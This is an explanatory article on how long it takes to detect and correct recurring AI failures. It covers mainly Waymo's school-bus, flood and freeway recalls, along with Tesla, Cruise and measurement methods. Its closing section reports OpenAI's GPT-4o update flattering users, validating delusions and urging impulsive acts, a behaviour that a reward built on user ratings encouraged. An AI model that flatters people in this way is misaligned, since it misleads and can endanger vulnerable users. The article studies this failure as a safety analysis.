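# The delay between early warning signs and correction of recurring AI failures

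## What the delay consists of and how it is measured

A deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system that fails once will often fail again in the same way. Its copies run the same software, so conditions that cause one copy to fail tend to cause the others to fail too, until someone changes the software or stops using it in those conditions. The delay between early warning signs and correction is the time from the first observation that pointed to such a failure until a working fix is in place. It ranges from days to years. Researchers in computer security and public health were measuring comparable delays before anyone did so for AI, and much of the method comes from those fields.

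Much of the public evidence concerns driverless fleets, chatbots and recommender systems, which differ in who sees a failure first.

A driverless fleet is a set of self-driving cars under one operator, such as the taxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Waymo owns its cars, keeps their sensor records and can send new software to all of them, so it usually holds the earliest record of a failure. However, holding the record does not mean that Waymo has recognised the failure, and bystanders sometimes notice it independently. Education Week (2026) reported that cameras mounted on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo taxis illegally passing the buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cited 19 incidents that the city's school district had documented by late November 2025.

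The user of a chatbot is the first person to see a failure, and often the only one. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that in a product with millions of monthly users, even a small probability of invented facts can affect thousands of people. Each of them sees one bad answer and cannot tell how many others got it. Providers run automatic classifiers over conversations, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A silent failure is one that sets off no automatic alarm and comes to light through a user, an audit or chance.

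A recommender system ranks or selects posts, videos or products for each user, usually by predicted engagement. Its failures may not be visible to any individual. Paeth and colleagues describe harms that emerge across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them, which leaves the company's own analysts in the best position to notice, because they can compare large groups of users. Sidhu and colleagues argue instead that companies may miss diffuse harms entirely, and that only reports from the people affected will then reveal them. They can both be right, since a teenager can report a run of disturbing videos, but only aggregate data can show whether a change in the ranking doubled the number of teenagers who get one.

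### What counts as one failure

Measuring the delay first requires defining what recurs. A failure pattern is a recurring behaviour whose instances the same concrete measure could detect or prevent. For example, if a chatbot keeps giving out a disconnected number for a crisis line, all the instances belong to one pattern because one correction to its reference material would prevent them. "The chatbot states falsehoods" is not a failure pattern, because no single measure would stop every falsehood.

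*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests nearly the same test for developers deciding when they have tested enough: a failure is new if the mitigations already in place would not address it. The AI Incident Database, which Paeth and colleagues edit, groups incidents by cause instead. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a "variant" as an incident that shares the causative factors of a known one, produces similar harms and involves the same system. However, outsiders seldom know the causes. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of driverless-car accidents often lack the technical detail needed to tell one accident from another. Grouping failures by mitigation requires less knowledge, since one can know that a mitigation would work without knowing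 why the fault arises. But switching a system off prevents all its failures, so this test would group them all together unless it counts only mitigations that target the behaviour and leave the rest of the system running.

The measured delay can change several times over depending on how instances are grouped, as Waymo's school-bus failures show. Waymo gave its own dates for these in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice it had to file for a recall. Defined narrowly, the fault was that a car stopped for a school bus, computed that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus still had its stop arm out. The first known event occurred on 22 September 2025, and the corrected software had reached every car by 17 November, 56 days later. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese,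 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into continued violations on 9 November 2026. If the fault is defined broadly as driving past a stopped school bus, it was therefore still open 413 days after the first known event. The inquiry is partly meant to find out what caused the later violations, and until that is known, neither figure can be treated as the correct one.

How failures are grouped also affects how soon anyone notices a pattern. Li and colleagues took 5,001 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, identified at most 1,033 with failures, and had a language model describe each failure. They then clustered the descriptions into 538 categories, which averages fewer than two sessions per category. With groups that fine, most patterns look like one-off events. Coarse groups hide new faults in existing categories, and Li and colleagues observe that a tester may be able to stop sooner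 with a very coarse scheme.

### The stages, and what holds each one up

Onset is when the system first becomes susceptible to the failure, often at a software or model release. An early warning sign is an observation, available before correction, that pointed to the pattern if read correctly. Detection occurs when someone able to act recognises that something is wrong. Triage and diagnosis follow together. Triage means sorting reports by urgency and cause and assigning each to someone. Then someone must decide to act, engineers must build and deploy the fix, and someone must verify from later use that the failure has stopped. The table matches the dates in Waymo's notice to these stages.

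| Stage | School-bus fault, narrowly defined | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 20 August 2025: software release, in broad use from mid-September | None yet |
| First sign | 22 September: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds | Detection |
| Detection | October: engineers analyse a rise in such events | Detection |
| Triage and diagnosis | October: engineers identify the behaviour | Triage |
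| Decision | 30 October: a safety committee orders an update outside the usual schedule | Incentive |
| Deployment | 5 to 17 November | Incentive, and engineering time |
| Verification | In dispute a year later | Incentive, and detection again |

The detection barrier arises when too few people notice a failure or report it. At triage, there may be plenty of evidence of the failure but too little capacity to review it. The incentive barrier arises when correcting the failure requires someone to spend money, withdraw a service or admit a fault, while other people bear the harm of waiting. It can also act well before anyone decides whether to act, since a company that gains nothing from finding faults has little reason to look for them. Some of the delay isn't caused by any barrier, because writing and testing a fix takes time even when everyone wants it.

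Two intervals summarise the sequence. Detection time runs from onset to recognition, and correction time runs from the first sign to a fix shown to work. They overlap between the first sign and recognition, so adding them counts that period twice. Neither measures harm directly. Restricting where, when or how the system runs while engineers prepare a lasting fix can prevent most of the harm without shortening the correction time.

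Work on disease outbreaks shows that each stage of a delay can be timed separately. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 41 outbreaks and other health events in five countries against a target of seven days to detect an event, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the early response. Officials met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but met all three in only 27%. Timing the stages separately also helped identify the causes of delay. Detection problems arose mostly in clinics and communities, where the most common problem was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification was delayed most often at district or state level, and the most frequent obstacle to response was a lack of readily available resources.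 The countries chose the events themselves, retrospectively, so the percentages cannot be generalized to other events. Thailand has since applied the method to every event that met its national criteria, 1,435 in eighteen months, and half met all three targets, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

Such comparisons depend on fixed definitions. Bochner and colleagues date detection from the first record of an event by any source or in any system. Under that rule, Waymo detected its fault on 22 September, when its field monitoring logged a car moving off too early. The date would fall in October if detection required someone to recognise a problem. There is no agreed rule for AI. The European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues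 note that it formally defines none of them, so the "end" could be the day of the fix or the day the harm ceased. The start date can be just as hard to establish. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is still unclear when the faulty components entered that process.

The middle stages are also hard for outsiders to measure because they leave almost no public trace. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to reconstruct timelines for 3,758 software flaws that attackers had reportedly exploited, using every open machine-readable source they could combine. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws and evidence of a fix for 15.7%. They found no dates for when the vendor heard of a flaw or acknowledged the report. Without those dates,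 slow triage can't be separated from a slow decision. The available dates tend to be late, because a catalogue lists a flaw only after someone has seen an attack. In 1,041 cases, the recorded date of exploitation was only the day a catalogue listed or imported a batch of old entries.

### Unfixed faults, slow fixes and recurrences

A fault that has not been fixed has no correction time yet, but leaving it out makes repair look faster than it is. If two faults took 10 and 20 days to fix and a third remains open after 400, the average over completed repairs is 15 days, which is accurate but nearly useless because it ignores the third fault. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore keep unfinished intervals in their data and flag them as ongoing. They also warn that a missing record does not prove a flaw is unfixed, since 3,168 of the flaws in their data have no recorded fix.

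Faults that are fixed slowly distort averages in another way, by pulling the mean upwards. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study of how long attack code took to appear in public after a flaw was disclosed. The median was 2 days, but a few very long cases raised the mean to 91. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, ran simulations for Google and concluded that mean time to recovery, a standard measure in the software industry, is poorly suited to judging whether an organisation is improving. A median reported with its spread and the number of cases still open is harder to misread than a mean.

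Recurrence after a fix is the reappearance of the same visible failure after someone has declared the remedy complete. Waymo finished its update on 17 November 2025. That month, the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents after the company said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Coglianese reported that NHTSA has since said most of the incidents in its new inquiry came after the remedy. Observers on the street cannot tell whether the old cause survived the update or a different cause is producing the same behaviour. If the old cause survived, the fault was never corrected and the original delay continues. A different cause would mean that the first repair worked and a second pattern has begun, with its own onset.

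### Hindsight and the first warning sign

Waymo's notice describes the event of 22 September as one that "would subsequently be determined" to be the first known instance. That day, a car slowed for a bus and then drove on, with no collision or citation. Engineers identified it as a warning sign weeks later, when they went back through the records knowing what to look for.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short accounts of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred. In all 24 comparisons, students judged an outcome more likely when they were told it had occurred, by 10.8 percentage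 points on average, even when the report was false. The reported outcome also affected which details they considered relevant. Students told that the British had won gave much more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than students told that the Gurkas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known.

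Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results, so the strength of the bias is open to doubt. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one success in 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and failures in 2024 and 2025. But even unbiased investigators would have trouble dating a first sign. They search backwards from a known failure, so they find the events that match it and never count similar events that came to nothing. Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". A fairer record of a delay has two starting dates: that of the earliest matching event anyone later found, and the day somebody first wrote down a concern at the time. Only the time after the second date can fairly count as time in which people knew and did not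 act.

### How long detection takes when everyone is paying attention

Part of detection time is spent collecting enough reports to tell a real increase from chance. Suppose a type of failure produces an average of 2 reports a week, and a new release doubles that to 4. If reports arrive independently around a steady average, their number follows a Poisson distribution. At the old rate, 4 or more reports would arrive by chance in about 14% of weeks, so a team that investigated every such week would have about seven false alarms a year. Over four weeks, the expected number of reports is 8 at the old rate and 16 at the new one. At the old rate, 16 or more would arrive less than 1% of the time, so a team that received that many would have good grounds to act. Detection could still take longer than four weeks, because even at the new rate the chance of 16 or more reports in that period is only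 slightly above half.

If people report only one event in four, the team sees an average of one report every two weeks before the release and one a week after it. Reaching the expected counts of 8 and 16, and so the same confidence, then takes sixteen weeks, which is four times as long. Large changes are far easier to detect. A jump from 2 reports a week to 10 would show within a week, because at the old rate chance would produce such a count less than once in ten thousand weeks. Detection is therefore slow mostly when the increase is modest and few events are reported, which is the usual situation with diffuse harms.

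Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that applies the four-week test thirteen times a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, even though the chance for each test is less than 1%. Li and colleagues address the same problem in testing before release, where a developer keeps checking whether it is safe to stop. Their method keeps a running score of the evidence that the chance of meeting an unseen kind of failure has fallen below a chosen limit. The score falls with each new kind of failure and rises with each session that reveals none, and the error guarantee holds no matter when or how often the developer checks.

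### How a queue adds to the delay

Reports then wait for someone to read them. A team that can review 100 reports a week but receives 120 adds 20 a week to its backlog, which reaches 520 after 26 weeks. A report that arrives at that point waits 5.2 weeks if the team works in order of arrival. This wait counts towards the delay even though nobody has made a mistake. If arrivals drop back to 100 a week, the backlog stays at 520. To clear it in another 26 weeks with arrivals still at 120, the team would need to review 140 a week.

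Merging repeat reports is the remedy that requires less work. McGregor and colleagues proposed their variants partly because they expected that handling every event manually would quickly overwhelm the editors of an incident database. If software can attach 20 of the 120 weekly reports to patterns the team already knows, the queue stops growing. The risk, as with any coarse grouping, is that a new fault gets filed with an old one it resembles and nobody notices that it is new.

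Most teams would read the urgent reports first instead. That protects serious cases but leaves the reports that look least serious unread. If 20 more reports arrive each week than the team can review, the 520 left over after half a year are the lowest-rated, and nobody opens them while the overload lasts. A report of a car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on, without a collision or citation, could easily be one of them.

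## Recall filings and investigations of driverless cars

Waymo's engineers eventually examined the school-bus event of 22 September 2025, and US law required the company to publish roughly when. A vehicle manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must file a notice with NHTSA, with a dated account of how it reached that decision. Regulators, accident investigators and the Austin school district also wrote letters and reports about the same failure, so outsiders can check some of Waymo's dates and see what the company left out.

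### What a recall means for software

A recall usually sends a car's owner to a garage, but Waymo owns its cars and installs software remotely, so there may be nothing left to repair by the time it files the notice. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) says the school-bus recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road, but according to Waymo's notice to NHTSA, all of them already had the corrected software by 17 November 2025, 23 days before the company filed. The recall put on public record the defect, the remedy and the date Waymo considered the remedy complete. NHTSA can use that date to count the failures that came after it.

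NHTSA has conducted two kinds of inquiry into the school-bus failures. On 17 October 2025, it opened a preliminary evaluation to look for a defect. On 6 November 2026, it opened a recall query to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed one. It announced the query three days later and closed the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA can end a query by demanding a new or wider recall, but opening one is not a finding that the remedy failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the...* (2026) points out.

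### The school-bus case, stage by stage

The table counts days from the first known event. The company's own actions come from its notice.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software that introduces the fault | −33 |
| 22 September | First known event | 0 |
| 25 September | Earliest violation to bring a citation that Waymo ties to the fault | 3 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation | 25 |
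| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a software update outside the usual schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | Deployment begins | 44 |
| 17 November | Every car has the update | 56 |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands a halt during school travel hours | 59 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the notice | 79 |
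| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gives a car a wrong answer, and it passes a bus | 112 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens the recall query | 410 |

The 33 days before the first known event overstate how long the fault went unseen, because the release only came into broad use in mid-September. Waymo decided to change the software 38 days after that event, then took 6 days to validate the change and 12 to deploy it. About two thirds of those 56 days came before the decision, but engineers had also written the fix by then, so deciding alone must have taken less than 38 days.

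Waymo's notice does not give separate dates for detection and diagnosis within those 38 days. It dates the engineers' analysis only to "October", so they could have recognised the problem anywhere from 9 to 38 days after the first event. They were investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, which suggests that some of the delay came from waiting for enough events to show a rise. The earliest violation for which an outside authority is known to have issued a citation occurred on 25 September, 35 days before the decision. Waymo may have known about it for less time than that, because a citation can take a while to reach the company.

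NHTSA had much less information. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the summary that opened its evaluation, lists one media report and no complaints from the public. The report concerned a car in Atlanta that came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side as students were getting off on the right. Waymo's first known event has the same date, but the company describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and proceeded. It is unclear from the two documents whether they describe the same event. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, investigators reasoned that similar incidents were likely to have happened earlier.

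The recall decision came 15 days after the last car received the update. If the update worked, the known fault put nobody at risk during those 15 days, and the delay affected only the public record. Outside pressure was growing. On 24 November, Topka emailed to ask whether Waymo planned to file a recall for the fix, and the board decided to do so eight days later. NHTSA sent formal questions the next day in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). This timing does not prove that the agency prompted the recall, but Waymo's chronology omits the federal investigation, the district's demand and the email.

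### Why the cars drove on

Waymo attributes the fault to an August software release that interacted badly with an older feature. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and the software prioritized moving out of the way over staying where it was.

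The remedy changed that ranking, so a car should now stay stopped for a bus with flashing lights even if the car calculates that it is in the way. Waymo mentions other, unspecified improvements around school buses but does not say that it corrected the predictions. A wrong prediction could therefore still cause harm in other situations where the old ranking applies.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, asked why Waymo had not found or dealt with the behaviour behind the violations sooner if it was old. If it was new, he asked how it got through testing and how much miles driven on earlier software could count as evidence of safety. Waymo says the behaviour was new in the case of this fault. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but none of those miles tested the August release.

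The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a failure in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and three passenger vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed.

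A new ranking of priorities could not have prevented that mistake. To stay stopped, a car has to recognise the bus, read its signals, decide to yield and keep yielding, without acting on bad advice. A failure at any of these steps can look the same on a bus camera. In January the car stopped correctly, but its software had too little confidence in its reading of the signals and sent a query to a person, who answered it wrongly. A second check before a car may leave a possible school bus might have caught that error. Because this failure and the one Waymo recalled call for different remedies, they count here as different patterns, though the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

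Waymo also had trouble finding what was still wrong after the update. An article in the records of the Oregon Legislature quotes a school transport official who provided seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The official said that "another two or three violations" followed the test. A few hours in a parking lot may not be enough to reproduce a fault that depends on traffic, viewing angle or a remote assistant's answer.

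### Nineteen violations and twelve citations

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo's notice, filed three weeks later, lists 12 citations related to the fault. The figures do not contradict each other, because the notice counts citations rather than passes.

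The district counted violations whether or not they led to a citation, while Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to one software behaviour. Waymo's 12 therefore exclude its first known event, which brought no citation. Waymo's citations concern events between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the district's count began in August and continued for almost a week after 14 November. Waymo's total may also include citations from outside Austin. At least 7 of the district's 19 violations must therefore lie outside Waymo's 12, but the published totals do not show how many had a different cause. Any violations in the first weeks of term probably did, since Waymo knows of no event from this fault before 22 September.

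The five violations that the district counted after 5 November present a similar problem. The district wrote that Waymo had assured it, in a letter of that date, that software updates were in place. According to Waymo's notice, deployment began on 5 November and some cars did not receive the update until 17 November. A violation in that interval shows that the assurance was premature, but it is weak evidence of whether the update worked, because the car could still have been running the old software. Incidents after 17 November are a better test, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had pointed to at least three.

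NHTSA has found that most of the incidents it identified in its first evaluation happened after the remedy date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the public tallies as 19 in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. Bot Mutiny found that the agency's own summary lists eight citations from the Austin district and withholds the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. As a result, people outside NHTSA and Waymo don't know how many incidents the agency identified.

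### Testing Waymo's defence

Waymo stresses that the fault caused no collisions, and the investigators' accounts of the bus incidents agree, but there were too few incidents for this to be very reassuring. If each of the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta had carried an 11% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no collisions at all. One violation was a near miss. According to the Austin letter, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

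In December 2025 Waymo also told Axios that it believed the November update had made its cars better than people at handling stopped buses. *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports Waymo's statement that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that figure cannot support the claim about buses. Testing that claim would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall notice gives no figures.

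Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, based on what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis. He adds that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. That second comparison is unfair because Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, about as much as 7,700 American motorists who each drive 13,500 miles a year. The offence is also common among people. In the January video, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. Koopman's stronger point is that only 2% of offenders repeated the violation under the district's camera enforcement. All Waymo's cars share software, so a correction after one citation ought to reach them all.

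The best evidence in Waymo's favour is its statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny, that it has received no citations since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. The 12 citations in the recall notice came from about seven weeks of driving, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 34 in the roughly twenty school weeks between March and early November. Receiving none would be very strong evidence of improvement if cameras and police were enforcing the law as before and Waymo's count is complete.

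That claim is compatible with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents mostly happened over the winter. In that case, Waymo stopped the visible failure sometime in March, between 160 and 190 days after the first known event. That would be about three times the 56 days in its recall notice, but far less than the 410 days that had passed when NHTSA opened the query. The confidential counts would show whether this is right if they included dates.

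### The refusal to stop at school hours

On 20 November 2025 the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop running between 5:20 and 9:30 in the morning and between 3 and 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Over five school days, the restriction would have covered 24% of the hours in a week, including both rush hours. CBT News reported that, according to the district, Waymo refused, and that the company's statement did not explain why.

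Waymo had a case for refusing to stop the service. It had finished its update three days earlier and could reasonably have wanted to see whether it worked. Stopping would also have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers, which carries its own risk if Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes is right. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeats that claim. But Koopman suggests that Waymo could have kept the service running with safety drivers in the cars, or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from buses.

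Waymo's earlier inaction is harder to justify. On 30 October its committee considered the fault urgent enough to bypass the normal release schedule. The update then took 18 days to reach the fleet, and the notice mentions no restriction around school buses in the meantime. The last citation that Waymo links to the fault was for an event on 14 November. The argument for a restriction became stronger again in January, when violations continued after the problem had supposedly ended.

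### Three other Waymo recalls

Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 because they could hit gates, chains and similar obstacles. The company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused injuries, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports of 22 incidents, some involving objects that it thought a competent driver would avoid. The recall came at least 28 months after the first collision, but the repair took less time, since every affected car had the new software before the company filed. Waymo issued a separate recall after one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix, also in May 2024. Minor crashes into different objects may have looked unrelated at first, which could explain some of the delay before the federal investigation but not the year between its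 opening and the recall.

Waymo acted much faster on floods. On 20 April 2026 an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The company restricted its service the same day, keeping cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and decided on a recall four days later. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains no earlier event, but it calls the restrictions "additional", which suggests that Waymo already knew weather could be a problem.

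The quick restriction did not end the failure. SFist (2026) reported that about a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars that had driven into flooded areas. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended notice once it could describe one. The response time in the flood case was zero days, but the correction time could not be calculated as of those filings because there was no final remedy.

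Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, but the failure recurred after the restrictions were lifted. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a Phoenix construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. A committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had operational measures in place to improve its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, 38 days after the first event. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes this second restriction as a suspension of all highway service.

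According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars made these entries because they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also put a sensible aim above a more important one. The school-bus fix had evidently not corrected the priorities for road works. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June, 79 days after the first event.

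The failure recurred in the autumn. Rivers, citing documents for a further recall of 4,488 cars, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes three Waymo cars entering a closure on Route 101 and another that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. KQED places these events in the week of 9 November, which fits the recall documents better than the dates of 5 and 6 November given in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

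California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, 41 days after the first of the autumn incidents. Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy. It is unclear whether the June update failed or the autumn incidents had a new cause. Waymo decided for itself when to lift its earlier restrictions, but the DMV now requires it to demonstrate effective corrective action before its driverless cars return to California's freeways.

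These cases suggest that Waymo can restrict its fleet within a day when it wants to. It did so for floods and, after the second group of incidents, for freeways, but not for school buses. One possible reason is that a ban on certain roads in bad weather loses fewer rides than a ban on weekday rush hours. Another is that floods and freeway construction zones endanger Waymo's passengers and cars, while a car that passes a school bus mainly endangers children outside it. The filings do not show which consideration mattered, if either did.

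### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla's Autopilot had shown earlier that a software recall may not end a failure. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible for the car. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or a related feature hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The earliest of these crashes was in January 2018. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to give inattentive drivers more warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query because cars with the update were still crashing. The query was still open in late 2025.

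Almost six years passed between the first crash in the investigation and the recall, partly because Tesla sells its cars and does not receive data from every crash. NHTSA found that the company learned mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, which are a minority of those that police record. Waymo owns its fleet and does not have this problem.

Staff at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, withheld details of a crash from officials. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. According to lawyers Cruise hired to review the episode, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before company representatives met officials the next day, but the representatives did not point it out. The California DMV learned of it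 from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise no longer runs a taxi service.

### What the filings can and cannot show

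Recall notices are good evidence of when a company took formal steps. False statements to a regulator can be expensive, as Cruise's penalties show, which is a reason to trust the dates in these notices more than those in a press release. The notices also allow comparison of the stages within a single case. Waymo took 18 days to validate and deploy the update for the narrow school-bus fault after deciding on it, so engineering time cannot explain most of the delay.

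The manufacturer writes the chronology in a recall notice and chooses which events to include. The school-bus notice lists internal meetings but no outside warnings. The notices are also poor evidence of when a fault began. The flood and freeway recalls concern different faults, yet both cover systems produced from 17 March 2022, which is probably when the product began rather than when either fault arose. The school-bus fault has a usable start date because Waymo could name the release responsible.

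Companies can also amend recall notices after filing them. Waymo sent NHTSA the first version of its freeway recall notice on 17 June 2026 and promised to update it once the company had deployed a remedy. Only the amended version of 2 July shows that deployment had begun on 16 June, the day before the first filing. Both versions were filed too early to show whether the remedy would last until October.

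The filings are also a selective sample. A fault enters them once a company decides that it is a safety defect, often after a regulator has started asking questions. If engineers notice a fault early and fix it in a routine release, there may be no recall and no public dates, so the quickest corrections are probably missing. Faults that nobody recognises are also missing. Recalls therefore cannot be used to estimate how long Waymo, or the whole industry, typically takes to correct a failure.

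The NTSB's investigation may fill some of the gaps in the school-bus case. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in early 2026, and it should include a probable cause and recommendations that other companies can use. But investigators can only work from incidents that somebody recorded. Austin's count is high partly because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car pass a bus. In a city without cameras or witnesses, cars running the same software could pass just as many buses and leave no outside record.

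## Companies' own post-mortems of chatbot failures

A post-mortem is a company's own account of what went wrong in a failure and what it will change. The company usually decides whether to publish one and which dates to include. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published detailed post-mortems. Both companies run their models on servers they control, so they can often restore an earlier version within about a day. Most of the delay in these cases therefore came before anyone started on a fix.

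### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

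OpenAI's staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure lasted about five days, compared with 56 for Waymo's narrowly defined school-bus fault. OpenAI could correct it quickly partly because the behaviour was visible in a single conversation and there was an older version to restore.

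The first warning came before the release. OpenAI had checked the update with fixed sets of test questions, safety tests, hands-on sessions by expert staff and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. The test questions gave good results and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the experts' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

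A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often like answers that agree with them, so a flattering model scores well on a test of whether users like it. Adding users makes that score more precise without making it less misleading. The same preference had already affected the training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

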